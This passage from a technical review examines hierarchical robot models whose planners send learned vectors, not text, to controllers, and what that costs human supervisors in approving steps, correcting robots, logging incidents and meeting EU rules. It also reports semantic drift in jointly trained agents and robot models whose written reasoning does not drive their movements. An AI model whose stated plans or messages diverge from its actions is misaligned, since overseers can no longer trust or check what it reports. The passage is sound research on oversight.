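Cui and colleagues credit Latent Codes as Bridges (LCB), from 2024, as the first VLA with this two-level structure. Its planner is LLaVA, an open vision-language model with seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its controller is a much smaller network that could already carry out short written instructions. According to *From LLMs to Actions*, the combined system works like this:

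1. The planner takes in a camera image and a request, such as pushing the block nearest a corner to another block of the same colour.
2. It generates a short reply that names the two blocks and ends with the ACT token, the "act now" symbol.
3. Each layer of the language model computes a vector for each token. The system takes the vector that the last layer computes for the ACT token.
4. A linear layer multiplies this vector by a learned matrix to give z, a vector of the kind the controller expects. In a reconstruction by Cui and colleagues, the matrix turns 4,096 numbers into 512.
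5. The controller combines z with its latest observation and outputs a movement. It repeats this with new observations and the same z until the planner runs again.

In one set of tests the planner ran only once every 40 steps, and running it more often brought no significant benefit.

An ordinary word's last-layer vector helps determine which word comes next. The ACT token lets the model learn to pass information to the controller without overwriting the embeddings of ordinary words. This is the system's main protection against forgetting, but it is only partial because training also changes the language model through LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to weights that otherwise stay fixed.

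Training minimises a sum of three errors:

L = λ₁ L(policy) + λ₂ L(language) + λ₃ L(CLIP)

The λs weight the loss terms. L(policy) is the controller's error against recorded demonstrations. For the robot that pushes blocks, this is the distance between the recorded movement and the controller's own. A second controller generates movements by removing noise step by step, so its L(policy) is the error in removing that noise. In both cases the gradient passes from the controller through z and the matrix into the language model. L(language) is the usual error in predicting the next token, including both the reply and the ACT token at the end.

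L(CLIP) ties the vector to language. CLIP is a network that learned from captioned images to place matching pictures and texts close together. For each demonstration, the system runs the correct short instruction g through CLIP's text encoder, which stays frozen, and computes

cos(CLIP(g), z)

*From LLMs to Actions* prints this cosine as the loss. Minimizing it would push z away from the instruction, so the working code presumably uses the negative cosine or 1 minus the cosine.

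The CLIP loss term removes much of the freedom that end-to-end vectors usually have to change coordinates. Changing coordinates would misalign the commands with CLIP's fixed embeddings, which would usually increase this term. Commands from separate LCB training runs should therefore be roughly comparable.

The cosine term also works against one of the reasons for using a vector, which is that it can carry information a sentence leaves out. The closer z comes to the sentence's embedding, the less room it has for that information. Any extra information is in the length of z, which the cosine ignores, or in how far its direction differs from the embedding's, which training allows where the difference reduces the movement error enough.

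LCB was trained in stages. At first, the controller was frozen and only the language model was adjusted, because sudden gradients between two networks that had never worked together made training unstable. For the harder tasks, a scripted program with access to every block's true position generated the demonstrations, 400 for each reasoning task and 1,200 for each long one. In the long tasks, labels marked whether the robot was starting, continuing, switching to the next step or finished. These labels directly taught LCB when to move on to a new step, so its performance on long tasks doesn't purely measure what LLaVA already knew about planning.

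### The reply doesn't drive the robot

LCB produces a sentence and a vector but passes only the vector to the controller. If the sentence named the blue cube while the vector specified the red star, the arm would go to the red star.

The reply and z probably agree most of the time, because the same model learns to produce both from the same demonstrations. The ACT token also comes after the reply, so z can draw on the words the model has just generated. But L(CLIP) compares z with the correct instruction from the dataset, and no part of the loss compares it with the generated words. The model therefore learns this agreement only from examples in which both outputs were right, and it may not hold when a request is unlike those examples or when the model makes a mistake.

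*From LLMs to Actions* presents the separation as an advantage because LCB's planner can chat with the user and explain its reasoning. A LLaVA planner that the team fine-tuned to output the controller's instructions as text could no longer hold a conversation. In that text-only system, though, the controller receives exactly the sentence the user sees. LCB's explanation is more pleasant to read but less closely connected to what the arm does.

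### What the benchmark results isolate

CALVIN is a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm works at a desk with movable furniture and objects. The robot receives five instructions in a row, and the score is the average number it completes before the first failure. In the LCB experiments, training used three versions of the scene, and testing used a fourth with instructions reworded by GPT-4. LCB averaged 1.78 tasks, compared with 1.42 for the same type of controller given the instruction directly. LCB completed the first task in 73.6% of sequences and all five in 9.9%, compared with 65.2% and 6.1% for the controller alone.

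LCB adds a large language model, further training and a learned vector to the controller all at once, so this comparison can't show whether the vector works better than a sentence from a planner would. The controller alone also turns the instruction into a vector, a CLIP text embedding, and that encoder handles unfamiliar wording poorly. A language model that recognised the reworded instruction and passed on a familiar sentence might have improved performance just as much, and this is worth testing.

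Later results from Cui and colleagues also suggest that wording was the main issue. They connected a LLaVA planner to the same type of controller and ran all 1,000 of CALVIN's test sequences. The planner and its vector helped almost only when the wording was unfamiliar. With the usual instructions, the basic version of their system completed an average of 3.30 tasks per sequence, and the controller alone completed 3.27. With reworded instructions, the averages were 1.72 and 1.42.

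The other benchmark, Language Table, does include planners that send text. A simulated arm pushes coloured blocks around a flat surface. On the original tasks, which need little planning, LCB succeeded 80% of the time and the original controller 77%. *From LLMs to Actions* suggests the vector's flexibility and the language model's extra capacity as explanations for the improvement, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

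The harder tasks required sorting blocks into a corner by colour or shape, or working out which block a description referred to. The baselines paired the original controller with one of three planners that sent it sentences: unmodified LLaVA, GPT-4V with markers drawn on the image to help it locate objects, and LLaVA fine-tuned to output the exact instruction the controller needed. LCB outperformed these baselines on the sorting tasks.

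On the reasoning tasks, LCB's closest rival, a fine-tuned text planner, did nearly as well. It succeeded about as often as a controller that received the correct instruction every time, so better instructions could hardly have improved the result, and the remaining failures came mostly from the controller's execution. LCB matched or exceeded this level, but its joint training could also adjust the controller, while the text systems used the original one. A fairer test would fine-tune the text system's controller on the same demonstrations.

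### Training without the link to text

LCB's team found the CLIP term necessary. Cui and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the design, again with LLaVA and the controller from the CALVIN experiment, and training it with and without the term. They varied how much of the planner could change. Under ordinary fine-tuning, training adjusts the language model. In the frozen version it stays as it was. Prompt tuning also keeps the existing model fixed, and trains only what belongs to the new ACT token. These are the average numbers of CALVIN tasks completed in a row, with the usual wording:

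| Planner | With CLIP term | Without CLIP term |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 3.53 | 3.13 |
| Frozen | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| Prompt-tuned | 3.28 | 3.45 |

Two of these averages don't match the success rates printed beside them. The rates add up to 2.92 for the fine-tuned planner without the term, where the table has 3.13, and to 3.19 for the frozen planner without it, where the table has 3.33. Cui and colleagues also used only the first 100 test sequences. If we treat the runs as independent, the printed rates imply a standard error of roughly 0.25 for the difference between two averages. The gap of 0.17 under prompt tuning could therefore easily be due to chance, and the gap of 0.40 under fine-tuning is only suggestive. The fine-tuning gap calculated from the printed rates is 0.61, which would be stronger evidence.

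The controller was trained to respond to CLIP text embeddings before it was connected to LLaVA. If the planner can change freely and no constraint keeps z near those embeddings, further training can produce commands outside the range the controller was trained on. Cui and colleagues think this disrupts what the controller has learned about combining a command with its other inputs. Keeping most of the planner fixed limits this drift.

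Before training the whole system, Cui and colleagues normally adjust the layers that convert the planner's vector for the controller. When they skipped this step, the robot completed no tasks, whether the planner was frozen, fine-tuned or prompt-tuned. A pretrained controller evidently needs commands in something close to its own format from the start. Training a controller from scratch avoids the problem, but the robot then averaged only 2.85 tasks, against 3.53 with a pretrained controller.

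Cui and colleagues object to the CLIP term because it confines the planner to the kinds of command the controller already handles, which removes much of the benefit of adding a general language model. With reworded instructions, prompt tuning scored about the same with the term (2.09) as without it (2.13). Fine-tuning with the term scored 1.74, close to LCB's own result, and the frozen planner scored 1.46.

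These experiments measure task success, not how easy the vector is to interpret. The CLIP term helps with interpretation because it gives the vector a known reference in language. If a robot performs equally well without the term, a designer who cares only about performance has no reason to keep it.

### Which hidden states the controller receives

LCB passes down one token's vector from the last layer, but a vision-language model offers many others. For every piece of the image and every word, each layer computes a vector, known as a hidden state. Cui and colleagues compare what different teams select:

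| System | Planner | What the controller receives |
|---|---|---|
| LCB | LLaVA, 7B, fine-tuned | Last-layer state of the ACT token |
| DP-VLA | OpenVLA, 7B, frozen | Last-layer states for image and instruction |
| HiRT | InstructBLIP, 7B, fine-tuned | Image and instruction states, pooled together |
| RoboDual | OpenVLA, 7B, fine-tuned | States for the instruction and for the planner's own rough actions |
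| DexVLA | Qwen2-VL, 2B, fine-tuned | Language states |
| Helix | Not available | Not available |

"7B" means seven billion parameters. Pooling combines the states of many tokens into a summary, so it can lose information about where in the image a feature came from. RoboDual's planner already proposes actions, which its controller refines, so part of the planner's command directly concerns movement. GR00T N1, a related robot model, takes states from the middle layers of its language model. According to Cui and colleagues, it does this because those layers may hold more visual information and because stopping there saves time.

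They consider how to select hidden states the most complex open question in designing such robots. The choice also matters for interpretation, because a tool built to read LCB's single ACT vector would have no obvious counterpart in a robot whose controller attends to hundreds of image and word states.

GR00T N1 isn't in the table because Cui and colleagues count a robot as a two-level system only if the fast level has its own up-to-date sensor input, such as a camera image, and by their account GR00T N1 lacks this. Since every controller in the table observes the scene for itself, the vector it receives could be redundant. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the vector mostly repeated the instruction.

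### Helix

Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, brought the learned vector to a humanoid robot. Its planner is an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that runs 7 to 9 times a second. It takes in a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and an instruction in ordinary language, and reduces them to one continuous vector. It then places the vector in memory shared with the low-level policy.

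The controller has 80 million parameters, nearly ninety times fewer than the planner, and runs 200 times a second on a separate processor. Each planner update therefore covers between 22 and 29 controller steps. At each step, the controller reads the vector currently in memory, converts it into the format of its own visual features, and processes them together to output target positions for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. It receives the same kinds of image and body data as the planner, but its data are newer, so it can adjust to a partner robot's hand while the command stays the same.

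During training, Figure offsets the planner's and controller's inputs in time by about as much as the planner lags on a real robot. If both networks trained on inputs from the same instant, the controller would learn to act on fresher commands than it receives in use.

Helix learned from about 500 hours of people operating robots remotely. Another vision-language model labelled segments of these recordings with instructions that someone might have given the robot to get the behaviour shown. The whole system then trained in a single stage to reproduce the recorded movements from images and instructions, with gradients passing from the controller back through the latent vector into the planner.

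Helix's planner receives the language instruction, and movement error shapes the vector it passes to the low-level policy. Figure calls the vector's content "latent semantic representations" and says it encodes high-level intent. That may be accurate, since the planner began as a language model and different instructions do produce different behaviour. But Figure describes training the system end to end with a standard regression loss on actions. It describes no counterpart to LCB's CLIP term and nothing that ties the vector to a future state, so the vector is ungrounded.

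Alongside the movements, the controller outputs one readable signal about the task, an estimate of the percentage completed. Helix uses this estimate to decide when to stop, which helps it run several behaviours in sequence. A supervisor could also follow the estimate, but it doesn't show what the planner asked for.

Figure reports that robots running Helix picked up thousands of unfamiliar household items, and that two of them put away groceries together. When Figure told one to pick up the "desert item", it chose a toy cactus. So the vector interface can carry fairly abstract distinctions from a language model to the control of a humanoid's hands. But the announcement doesn't compare Helix with a version that uses a text command in place of the vector, so it doesn't show how much the vector itself contributes.

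### Helix 02 and Helix 2.5

In January 2026, Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* described a version of the design that controls the whole body and has a third level. The planner still interprets the scene and the instruction and sends learned vectors to the middle level. The middle level now receives data from palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors as well as from the head cameras and joints. It sets targets for every joint 200 times a second. Below it, a network with 10 million parameters turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. This network learned in simulation from over 1,000 hours of human movement and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

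Helix 02 therefore has two internal interfaces, one easier to read than the other. Joint targets have known units, so an engineer can compare the angle the middle level set for the left knee with the angle the knee reached. The planner's vectors can't be checked this way. But each joint target covers only the next moment, and the robot goes through thousands of them to put away one bowl. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, using 61 actions. The planner makes the decisions that organise those actions, such as which dish comes next, and its commands are the hardest to read.

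Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, announced a newer release, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test it on tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels. According to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, Helix 2.5 completed 56% of trials without any training in those homes. A model with the same architecture but without pretraining on Figure's large collection of human behaviour data completed 9%. The two models differed only in this pretraining, so the comparison shows the value of the data and doesn't test the command format.

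Helix 02 started from a pretrained vision-language model, whereas Helix 2.5 started from random weights and learned only from the human behaviour data before Figure adapted it to the tasks. This change could matter for interpreting the vectors. If Helix 2.5 keeps the learned vector, there is less reason to expect it to correspond to words, because the network producing it didn't begin as a language model.

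### A robot that keeps the text command

A person can take the place of the planner or the controller only if the commands between them make sense to people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's planner, which treats the controller as a tool. A developer declares which controllers are available, and the planner calls them during a task. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) explains that the controller Google released alongside it takes vision and language as input. Hansen and Xu tested the planner with a VLA on a real robot, with one in simulation, and with a person operating the robot by remote control. With π0.7, a person can replace the planner instead. Ai and colleagues coached it in words through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task new to the robot, and such coaching sessions can then be used to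 train an automatic planner. Neither substitution would work with Helix's vector, which no person could write or carry out. Yet a text command doesn't make the whole robot readable. Inside π0.7, a language model with 4 billion parameters takes the command as input, and a separate network with 860 million parameters produces the movements from the language model's internal activations, which are themselves a learned, unlabelled interface.

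## What supervisors lose when the command cannot be read

Besides standing in for the planner, someone responsible for a kitchen robot may need to approve risky steps, enforce house rules, notice trouble early, correct mistakes, and find out afterwards why a glass ended up in the bin.

### Approving a step and enforcing a rule

Suppose the owner wants to approve every step that involves glass. If commands are sentences, the robot can pause after the planner outputs "pick up the wine glass" and wait for an answer. People can also reject some commands just by reading them. When Shi and colleagues tried GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as the planner in Hi Robot, it produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle", as well as commands to pick up new objects while the gripper was still full.

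A program can check the same sentences against a standing rule, such as "never put glass in the bin". A simple word filter would miss "throw that away", so the program would probably need a language model and the camera image. But the program would at least have a statement of what the robot is about to do.

If the command is a vector, the robot's owner has to approve several hundred numbers, and a rule about glass can't be applied because the vector contains no words to match it against. The owner can either let every command through or stop the robot.

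Supervisors who cannot read the planner's commands could instead restrict which ones it can send. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, an agent whose planner chooses one of eight options for each of eight slots. A decoder turns this code into a goal vector for the controller, and another network can turn the goal into an image for people. An engineer could forbid any code that led to trouble in testing, but there are 8⁸ codes, about 16.8 million, and codes similar to a forbidden one may decode to nearly the same goal.

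Limits on force and speed work with any command format because they act on the movement. A cap on grip force protects the glass and the owner's fingers whatever the planner commands, but it doesn't stop the robot from gently placing the glass in the bin.

The robot could also predict the result of a step before taking it. *Do What You Say* describes a system that writes a plan for the next subtask, generates several movement sequences and simulates the outcome of each. A vision-language model then picks the sequence whose outcome best matches the plan. This improved success by 8% on familiar tasks, and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of skills.

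That check needs the written plan because the model compares the outcomes with it. With a grounded subgoal, a system could compare embeddings instead, but this would only show whether the robot will reach the subgoal, not whether the subgoal is acceptable. A person could look at the simulated outcome and see the glass in the bin, whatever the command format. The tests were run in simulation, using copies of the environment to make the predictions. Predictions about a real kitchen would be less reliable.

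### Watching for trouble

A readable command gives a supervisor some warning because it comes before the movement. If a cup and a knife lie side by side, an arm reaching for one looks much like an arm reaching for the other until the last few centimetres. A supervisor who reads "pick up the knife" can tell which object is the target before the arm moves.

Shi and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they scored Hi Robot. An evaluator judged whether each of the planner's commands fitted the user's request and the scene. The robots without a planner produced no commands, so the evaluator had to guess their goals from their behaviour. A supervisor watching a robot with vector commands has to make the same guess while the arm is moving.

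Text can also show why a robot has stopped making progress. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding et al., 2024) describes a robot that predicts a short phrase, such as "move arm forward", before each movement. In one task it often grasped a packet of oatmeal and then got stuck, predicting "close gripper" over and over. Anyone reading the phrases could tell what had gone wrong. Without them, a stationary arm might mean a jammed motor, a stuck planner or a robot waiting for something.

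Some monitoring still works when the command is a vector. Software can track force, speed and Helix's estimate of how much of the task is complete. It can also raise an alarm when a vector lies far from those in the training data, but a command to pick up the knife wouldn't trigger that alarm if the training data contained similar commands.

### Correcting the robot mid-task

Spoken and typed corrections have worked well on robots whose controllers learned to respond to them. A user of RT-H can read the phrase the robot is following, press a key and type another, which goes straight to the step that computes the movement. The robot learned more than 2,500 phrases, which a program derived from recordings of the arm's motion.

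On eight difficult tasks, such as opening a jar of pistachios, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time by itself and nearly every time when a person corrected its phrases. Belkhale and colleagues then trained it on 30 corrected episodes per task, which raised its unaided success rate to 63%. They also corrected an older model, RT-2, by taking over the arm with a remote control. Training RT-2 on the same number of these corrected episodes lowered its success rate from 25% to 13%.

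The robot didn't strictly need words, since its average performance fell only slightly when numbers standing for automatically grouped movements replaced the phrases. But a person could hardly have corrected the robot by choosing among unexplained numbers.

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) let people correct a two-armed robot by voice as it packed a bag, prepared trail mix or cleaned a plate. The person says "stop" and then gives a command such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which temporarily replaces the planner's command. Without corrections, the original robot never got all three items into the bag. Live corrections raised success rates at the various stages of these tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After the planner was retrained on the corrections, success rates with nobody speaking were 15 to 45 points higher than the original robot's.

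A separate planner also helps a robot respond to corrections. A version of Hi Robot without one, trained on the same data, often went back to clearing everything off the table.

General-purpose VLAs have done much worse with advice about how to move. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, collected failed attempts at simulated tasks and had a vision-language model write a specific correction for each. They then reran every attempt from the same starting position. These are the results for three general models, pooled over 390 failures:

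| Change on the second attempt | Failures that became successes |
|---|---|
| Correction added | 12.8% |
| Correction added, with its advice reversed | 11.8% |
| No correction, different random noise | 28.2% |

The plain retry had an advantage because the corrected attempts kept the random noise of the original failure. Comparing good advice with reversed advice avoids this problem, and it shows almost no benefit from the content of the correction. When another model supplied advice at every check during a task, success fell from 69.4% to 56.5%.

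Robot datasets usually attach one instruction to a whole episode, so a model has little opportunity to learn what "a bit lower" should change. Park and colleagues retrained the models with descriptions of each segment's movements. The robots then moved in the direction the correction specified in about 84% of episodes, up from 53%, which was close to the 50% expected by chance. Task success didn't improve consistently, and the retrained models still failed at harder instructions, such as following a given path around a transparent barrier. Supervisors can therefore correct a robot through text only to the extent that its controller has learned from similar text.

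A good correction can also come too late. In a simulated test from *RoboThink* (2026), a robot began the wrong task and received the right instruction after three batches of movements. It completed the right task in 7% of episodes. When it retraced its movements first, success rose to 91%, because it had returned to a situation from which it could do the new task. Retracing needs only a record of the movements, so it could also help a robot that receives its commands as vectors.

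A person can still correct Helix by changing the instruction to its planner but, unlike users of RT-H and Yell At Your Robot, they can't bypass the planner. If the planner keeps mistaking the glass for plastic, nobody can type the right command for the controller. Engineers may be able to steer the robot by altering the vector, but they would first have to learn which changes produce which behaviour.

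A supervisor can also correct the movement and leave the command alone. In *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), a person watches a failed attempt and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds the resulting correction to the robot's own movements. The team tested the method on robots that take text instructions, but it doesn't depend on a readable command.

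After the team moved the base of a real robot arm, one such sentence per run raised its success at picking up and placing familiar objects from 10 to 30 out of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. Success at folding a shirt and stacking boxes stayed at zero.

The push can only correct how far or how hard the robot moves. Kwon and colleagues found this problem in 22% of the instructions on which one robot model, π0.5, failed in simulation. Most of the other failures involved the wrong object or a misunderstood request, and pushing the arm down a little won't make it pick up a different bowl. On one task, applying the correction to every attempt fixed 5 of 9 failures but caused 8 of 41 otherwise successful attempts to fail.

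### Reconstructing an incident

Suppose a robot puts a glass in the bin and its owner wants to know why. A text log might show that the command was "put the plastic cup in the bin". That would suggest the planner mistook glass for plastic, and the camera image from that moment would help to confirm it. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes a robot with an even more informative record. A language model writes the robot's behaviour as a program, and a trace of the program's execution links a person's complaint to the code responsible.

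Storage isn't what stops anyone from keeping a similar log of vectors. A command of 512 numbers, the size in the reconstruction of Latent Codes as Bridges, takes up 2,048 bytes at 4 bytes per number. At 8 commands per second, roughly the speed of Helix's planner, an hour's log comes to

512 × 4 × 8 × 3,600 = 58,982,400 bytes

or about 59 MB. A robot that worked eight hours a day would fill about 172 GB in a year, which fits on an ordinary disk. The camera images would take up far more space. One small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored uncompressed 8 times a second, comes to about 4.3 GB an hour.

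The log would be much larger for a robot whose controller receives many hidden states. If the planner passed down 300 vectors of 4,096 numbers each time, an hour of logs would take about 142 GB. A company could instead store the planner's inputs and recompute the vectors when needed, if it had kept the same software and weights.

Keeping the log is cheap, but the numbers mean little without the observations and model versions of the time. An auditable record would need at least:

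- every command, with the times at which the planner issued it and the controller began using it, since the controller may be acting on an old one
- the images, instruction and any earlier conversation that the planner received
- the controller's own observations, its output and the movement the robot actually made
- the exact weights and software of the planner, the controller and any layers between them
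- the random seeds, which determine the noise some controllers use to generate movements
- every human intervention, and every occasion on which a safety limit changed or stopped a movement.

Park and colleagues turned 28.2% of the failures into successes by retrying them with only the seed changed, so an investigator who replayed an incident with a new seed might see the robot succeed.

Old versions of the planner also take little storage, about 14 GB each for a model with 7 billion parameters at 2 bytes per parameter. But if a company overwrites the weights at every update, last month's vectors may become impossible to interpret. A text log is less vulnerable to this, because "put the plastic cup in the bin" remains readable after the model that wrote it is gone.

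### Deciding whether the planner or the controller was at fault

When the command is text, an investigator can start by comparing it with the movement. If the command was "put the plastic cup in the bin" and the object was glass, the planner made the mistake. If the command was "put the glass on the shelf" and the glass went into the bin, the controller made the mistake. The distinction matters when one company supplies the planner and another supplies the controller.

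Text commands also let researchers test the two parts separately, because a person can take the planner's place. When an expert gave the commands, Hi Robot's controller worked almost flawlessly, so most of the system's failures must have come from its planner. In *Yell At Your Robot*, however, performance was still far from perfect with a person correcting the robot, and Shi and colleagues concluded that further progress would have to come from the controller. *Do What You Say* also attributes most failures to the controller, since its robot wrote correct plans every time on familiar tasks.

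A grounded subgoal allows part of this diagnosis. The system can measure whether the robot reached the state the planner specified. If it did and the result was bad, the planner selected a poor subgoal. If it didn't, the controller may have failed, or the subgoal may have been impossible to reach.

With an ungrounded vector, the question is hard even to state, because no outside standard determines what a given vector should make the controller do. An investigator could try feeding the controller vectors from successful episodes. Otherwise, they can conclude only that the high-level policy and the controller together put the glass in the bin.

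### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The systems must also be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

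None of these provisions requires the commands inside a robot to be readable. People must be able to interpret the system's output, but that output could arguably be the robot's movement. The Act also leaves the means of oversight open, though a regulator might argue that nobody can notice an anomaly in a plan they can't read. Many kitchen robots may fall outside these duties anyway, because the Act as adopted treats AI in a machine as high-risk mainly when the AI performs a safety function and the machine needs an independent assessment.

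The original text applied these duties to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer should check the current consolidated text before relying on either pair of dates.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closer to requiring a record of decisions. It covers machines with some autonomy whose behaviour can evolve. When software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decision-making, and the data must remain available for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must remain available for five years after each software upload.

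The regulation doesn't require that a person be able to read the decision data directly, so logged vectors might be enough if the manufacturer could explain them to an authority that asked. A manufacturer could also put all the safety functions in a separate unit that limits force and speed, and record that unit's decisions. On a plain reading, the duty might then not cover the planner's vectors at all.

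### When the words mislead

A supervisor who relies on text assumes that the words have their ordinary meaning. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) shows how training can change that meaning. In its simplest example, a planner sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". A controller that sees only the message then presses a button. Both earn a reward if the controller presses red for a triangle or blue for a square.

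Let p be the probability that the planner names the right button, and q the probability that the controller presses the button named. The pair succeeds when both do as expected or when both do the opposite, so the probability of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Training changes p at a rate proportional to q − ½, and q at a rate proportional to p − ½. Suppose q starts at 0.7, so that the controller mostly understands the messages, but p starts at 0.2. Then q falls faster than p rises, because p is further from ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever p + q starts below 1, the controller ends up doing the opposite of what it is told. Here both probabilities end at 0, so the planner sends "push blue" for the triangle, the controller presses red, and the pair earns the full reward every time.

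A milder version of this problem appeared in a strategy game. The planner and controller first learned from 5,392 games in which one person gave instructions and another carried them out. Training the planner and controller together to win then raised their win rate from 30.3% to 65.7%, but the controller sometimes built spearmen when the instruction was to build swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger, so this error helped win games.

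The planner could choose only from 500 instructions that people had written. This kept every instruction grammatical and familiar, but it didn't determine how the controller would respond to each one.

Sharing one controller among planners trained for different versions of the game reduced the drift. Jacob and colleagues summed, across unit types, the probability that the controller built something other than the unit named, and the total fell from 2.98 to 1.98. When they paired each controller with the original planner, which had learned only from people, the shared controller won 60.7% of games and the unshared one won 48.4%. In the two-button game, sharing a controller between planners with opposite tasks provably eliminates the drift if the planners start with the same habits and q starts above ½. A habit that makes one planner's messages misleading makes the other's accurate, so the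 planners' initial effects on the controller cancel out.

Words can also have their ordinary meaning and still have little to do with the robot's movements. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports tests on DeepThinkVLA, a robot model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. When researchers altered the text, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and fed it back to the model, task success did not change significantly. The text had some effect, since removing it changed what the gripper did in 18.6% of comparisons and replacing it with gibberish did so in 22.2%. But the altered statements didn't shift the movements in the direction their meaning would suggest.

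*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar result for instructions. On one set of simulated tasks, replacing a noun in the instruction generally reduced success at the original task less than replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence did. A robot that followed the changed instruction should usually have failed at the original task.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, had an annotator compare a driving model's written reasoning on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning. The predicted path often became more accurate even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. The team then trained a model to keep its scene description, reasoning and path consistent, and this model responded better to unusual scenes that the team had created by editing images.

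Consistency still doesn't prove that the reasoning produced the path. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model could write a consistent explanation while computing its movements in some other way. Suppose the car changes lanes and the stated reason is a fallen tree. A better test is to remove the tree from the image and see whether the car goes straight on. The same test works on a robot with vector commands, though it's harder to know what to remove without a stated reason.

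These findings apply most directly to models that write reasoning alongside their actions, or whose controller can work out the task from the scene. Latent Codes as Bridges separates text from action by design, because the controller never receives the sentence a person sees. At the other extreme, people could change RT-H's movements by changing its phrases, even to ones that didn't normally belong to the task. This worked because training had closely connected the phrases to the movements.

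Even RT-H's controller carried out the same command in quite different ways. "Move arm forward" made the arm tilt towards a napkin in one task, and angle downwards and rotate its gripper to avoid a cereal dispenser in another. This flexibility helps the robot, but it means that a person who approves a command doesn't approve a specific movement. An owner who agrees to "put the knife in the sink" hasn't seen the path the knife will take, or how fast it will pass someone's hand. A robot with readable commands therefore still needs limits on force and speed.

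## Whether the controller follows the vector

It makes sense to check whether the controller follows the subgoal vector before putting much work into reading it. A perfect reader for the kitchen robot's vectors might translate the current one as "pick up the cup". If the controller acts on the vector, the supervisor now knows something about what the robot will do in the next few seconds. But the controller might be working from its own camera and reach for the nearest object whatever vector it receives. The translation would then be correct but of little use for predicting what the robot will do.

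*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) points out that being able to decode something from a VLA doesn't establish that the model uses it to guide action. Foutter and colleagues call the stricter standard mechanistic faithfulness. Under this standard, overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" has to change how the car drives.

### A vector that mostly repeats the instruction

Cui and colleagues tested how much their controller depends on up-to-date vectors. They ran the LLaVA planner either at every controller step or once every 60 steps. Their controller never runs for more than 60 steps, so in the slower setting it received one vector at the start and used it throughout. Performance was about the same in both settings, even when the objects were moving.

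The controller's results without a planner help to explain this. It succeeded in 82% of trials when the object stood still, 84% when it moved left and 80% when it moved in a circle, but only 46% when it moved forward. A controller that can track a moving block with its own camera loses little by keeping an old vector if it needs the vector only to identify which block to pick up.

Cui and colleagues then looked for the words whose embeddings were most similar to the vector while a blue block moved steadily to the left. The ten nearest words mostly reflected the object, spatial relation and action in the instruction, with some noise. "Right" scored higher than "left" throughout, perhaps because it also means "correct". The scores of the spatial words hardly changed as the block moved. They concluded that the planner was mainly passing on the meaning of the instruction.

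A list of nearest words can miss information that no single word expresses, such as a position in centimetres. The timing experiment doesn't have this weakness, and it also suggests that the controller gets little up-to-date information about the scene from the planner.

Two further experiments seem at first to contradict this. In one, Cui and colleagues removed the planner's images, and the average number of CALVIN tasks completed in a row fell from 3.45 to 1.77. In the other, they added layers that predicted the arm's position, rotation and gripper state from the vector, and used the prediction error as an auxiliary loss to help train the ACT token. This raised the average to 4.01.

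| Version | 100 sequences | 1,000 sequences | 1,000 sequences, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | – | 3.27 | 1.42 |
| Planner without images | 1.77 | – | – |
| Standard planner | 3.45 | 3.30 | 1.72 |
| Planner with auxiliary loss | 4.01 | 3.45 | 2.26 |

A vector can depend on the planner's image without tracking changes in it. For example, LLaVA might need a single image of the desk to work out what an instruction refers to. But the planner without images did much worse than no planner at all, and the gap is far too large for the smaller number of sequences to explain. The controller evidently didn't need the planner to describe the scene. More likely, LLaVA summarizes the instruction poorly when the image is missing because it learned from images and text together.

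The drop also shows that the controller used the vector, because a controller that ignored it would have done equally well with a bad one. CALVIN's tasks all take place at the same desk, so the camera image alone doesn't determine which task comes next. The results are consistent with a controller that used the vector to determine what to do and its own camera to locate objects.

The auxiliary loss may have added visual information, as Cui and colleagues intended, but with the usual wording its benefit shrank from 0.56 on 100 sequences to 0.15 in the full test of 1,000. The smaller gain is about twice the standard error if we treat the runs as independent. With reworded instructions, the gain was clearer, at 0.54. The controller still did almost as well without fresh vectors, since running the planner once instead of every 10 steps lowered the averages only from 3.45 to 3.44 and from 2.26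 to 2.20.

All of this took place in simulation, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully verified some of their claims. If the finding holds for other robots of this kind, a supervisor who decoded the vectors would mostly recover the instruction they already had.

### When the scene gives the task away

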